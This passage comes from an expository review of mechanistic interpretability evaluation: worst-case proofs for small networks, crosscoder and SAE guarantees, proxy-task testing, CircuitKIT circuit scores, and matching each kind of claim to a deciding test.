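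A score of zero does not show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues, who propose a competing account, wrote the proof for the coset account themselves, and they accept that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their own account also implies the coset pattern, so the pattern Stander and colleagues described is real. But many sets of weights would fit the coset description, including some that would not solve the task, so the description leaves out part of what makes the network work.

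The new account also explained an old puzzle about why networks learn one four-dimensional way of representing rearrangements much more often than another. According to Wu and colleagues, the common one needs as few as 25 neurons, whereas the rare one needs at least 100.

### Proofs for larger models

These networks are tiny, and worst-case reasoning gets much harder as models get deeper. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a rule of this form:

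error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer could magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten. In real networks, small errors often don't build up like this, but a proof can't use that fact unless the explanation includes a reason for it. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest that researchers might in future settle for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case guarantees.

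The proofs described so far also had to be designed by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations in many layers. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

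Part of the problem is that several latents usually affect the same neuron, while the proof accounts for only the largest. The researchers added a training penalty that raised the largest latent's average share from 30% to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. So among these crosscoders, it is harder to prove anything about the ones that reconstruct activations best.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a more modest guarantee. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms and prove a limit on how far an SAE or transcoder can depart from the original layer anywhere in the region containing the resulting activations. This would catch mistakes like the one in Olah's toy model, where a transcoder memorised one input and could go wrong on nearby inputs.

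For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind cut the largest possible error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee that only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active latents would stay in the top 20 after rewording; they had no proof either way for the rest. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word.

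Their guarantees cover one layer at a time, because the software that checks such proofs can't yet handle a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar software to find circuits with guarantees over a continuous range of inputs, and has the same limitation. For now, researchers can use proofs to decide between explanations of a small network or a single layer, but not between competing circuits in a large model.

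### Practical tasks

Researchers working on large models can instead ask which explanation is more useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose working on proxy tasks chosen so that success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say the point of this proposal is to judge progress by results on these tasks rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction or sparsity.

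There is a good case for judging explanations by how well they perform on tasks. SAEs with excellent reconstruction have often done worse than simple linear probes, and their reconstruction scores could not have revealed this. The comparison with a simple method is essential because a method can do well on a task without providing any understanding of the model.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduces CircuitKIT. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no questions, changing only the 30% of the weights that a circuit marked as important. This hardly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 11.05 to between 12.0 and 14.1, compared with between 14.2 and 22.0 when they trained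 all the weights. But when they trained a random 30% of the weights, perplexity was between 11.7 and 13.9, and average accuracy on the questions was the same as with the circuits. The benefit therefore came from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

The best explanation can also depend on the practical task, so anyone choosing an explanation by its usefulness has to specify the use. Seth and colleagues used several circuits to decide which 30% of the same model to delete. Pruning with IBCircuit, which trains a mask over the model's parts, kept 98.6% of the original accuracy on the questions but raised perplexity to 156. Pruning with EAP-IG raised perplexity only to 35.5, but the model kept just 57.1% of its accuracy. A standard pruning method that uses no circuit kept all of the accuracy, with a perplexity of 94.

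Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that still holds outside the task. Two explanations might work equally well on the proxy even though only one of them works on the real goal. They cite the SAE probes that failed on shifted data. Smith and colleagues' linear probe, by contrast, stayed almost perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks, although nobody had explained how it worked. But researchers had no reason to expect this result before running the test. Having such a reason matters most for situations that they can't safely or easily test in advance.

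Complete reverse engineering would provide such reasons. Wu and colleagues hold that rigorous knowledge of a model's mechanism should yield a guarantee about its performance. To meet this standard, an explanation has to account for every part that could change the answer, or at least bound the harm that part could do, so that unexplained parts can't cause unexpected failures. But even for networks with one hidden layer, they met this standard only about half the time.

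Joshi and colleagues argue that different uses need different amounts of understanding, and they don't ask for complete understanding. A classifier can work well even if every latent mixes several concepts. Steering needs the latents for one concept to be separate from those for other concepts, and editing a single fact may require each latent to represent exactly one thing. Good classification results are therefore weak evidence that the same latents will work for editing.

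### Several scores together

CircuitKIT scores each circuit in six ways, including faithfulness under different ablations, stability when the discovery data change, advantage over random circuits and performance on a related task. Seth and colleagues compared six methods for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP, and CD-T traces how much each part contributes without gradients. The last column counts how many of the 15 best-known IOI heads were among each method's top choices.

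| Method | Faithfulness (altered prompts) | Faithfulness (zeros) | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

No single score is enough to compare these methods. The three EAP methods all score perfectly when activations are replaced with ones from altered prompts, but their scores differ widely when activations are replaced with zeros. CD-T has high faithfulness on both measures but doesn't rank any of the known heads highly. Seth and colleagues conclude that it found an equally faithful circuit of a different kind. That may go too far, because with the same settings in two other models, the circuits contained about 70% of all the components, so CD-T's circuit could well include many of the known heads at lower ranks.

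Reporting several scores can also prevent a serious misreading. In a Qwen model, a circuit for refusing harmful requests had a faithfulness of 0.85 when the replacement activations came from harmless requests. When the replacement activations were zeros, its faithfulness was −2.61, which means the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. Using that circuit to predict the model's behaviour would have given the opposite of what the model does.

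A set of scores doesn't decide between two explanations if each does better on some of them. Researchers could then emphasise whichever scores favour their own circuit, unless they said beforehand which score would decide. Agreement between scores is also weaker evidence than it looks when they all come from the same prompts. If those prompts can't distinguish the explanations, as when every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt has the names in the same order, adding more scores doesn't help.

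### Stating what a claim covers

Some explanations seem to compete only because nobody has said exactly what they claim. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. They distinguish three kinds of question, using refusal as an example:

- Do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse?
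- Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse?

Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next. A probe may detect refusal very accurately from activations that have no effect on whether the model refuses. Changing some activations may make refusals more common on average but still fail on a given prompt or a new kind of jailbreak. The third question is easier to study in neural networks than in people, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But they still have to choose the new value and decide what else to keep fixed.

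In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Their judgments relied partly on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so the study doesn't show how many of the claims are wrong.

Researchers could say that 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on Wang and colleagues' sentence templates, under mean ablation at the specified positions, rather than calling those heads "the" indirect object identification circuit. This wording allows that other circuits may work equally well or be correct under zero ablation.

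Researchers should also specify which models a claim covers. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit research examines one model, often at one point in training. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The overall mechanisms were fairly consistent, but the components that carried them out kept changing. Two papers that name different heads might therefore describe the same mechanism.

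### Matching the test to the claim

Once researchers have stated a claim precisely, it is usually clear which test should decide.

| Claim | Deciding test |
|---|---|
| This explanation predicts the model's answers better | Predictions made in advance on contested prompts |
| This explanation helps people to understand the model | Observers' accuracy, compared with an explanation based only on inputs and outputs |
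| These parts carry the behaviour on these prompts | A stated ablation, compared with random parts and parts for other tasks |
| This is how the network solves the whole task | Guaranteed accuracy for a given length of proof |
| This explanation is useful for a particular purpose | Results for that purpose, compared with the best simple method |

When judging predictive power, researchers should give contested prompts more weight than the other tests, because these prompts measure it directly and work on models of any size. A lower faithfulness score is not a good reason to reject an explanation that better predicts the model's behaviour on contested prompts. If that explanation was right about nine of ten contested prompts from the original distribution but only five of ten after a controlled change, researchers should report both results, since an average would not show where the explanation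 stops working.

Sometimes two explanations predict the same answer for every input, as in the group multiplication dispute. If a proof isn't feasible, researchers can look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, such as switching off a component that is replaceable under only one of them. If they find no input or intervention that separates the two, the evidence supports only what the explanations have in common.
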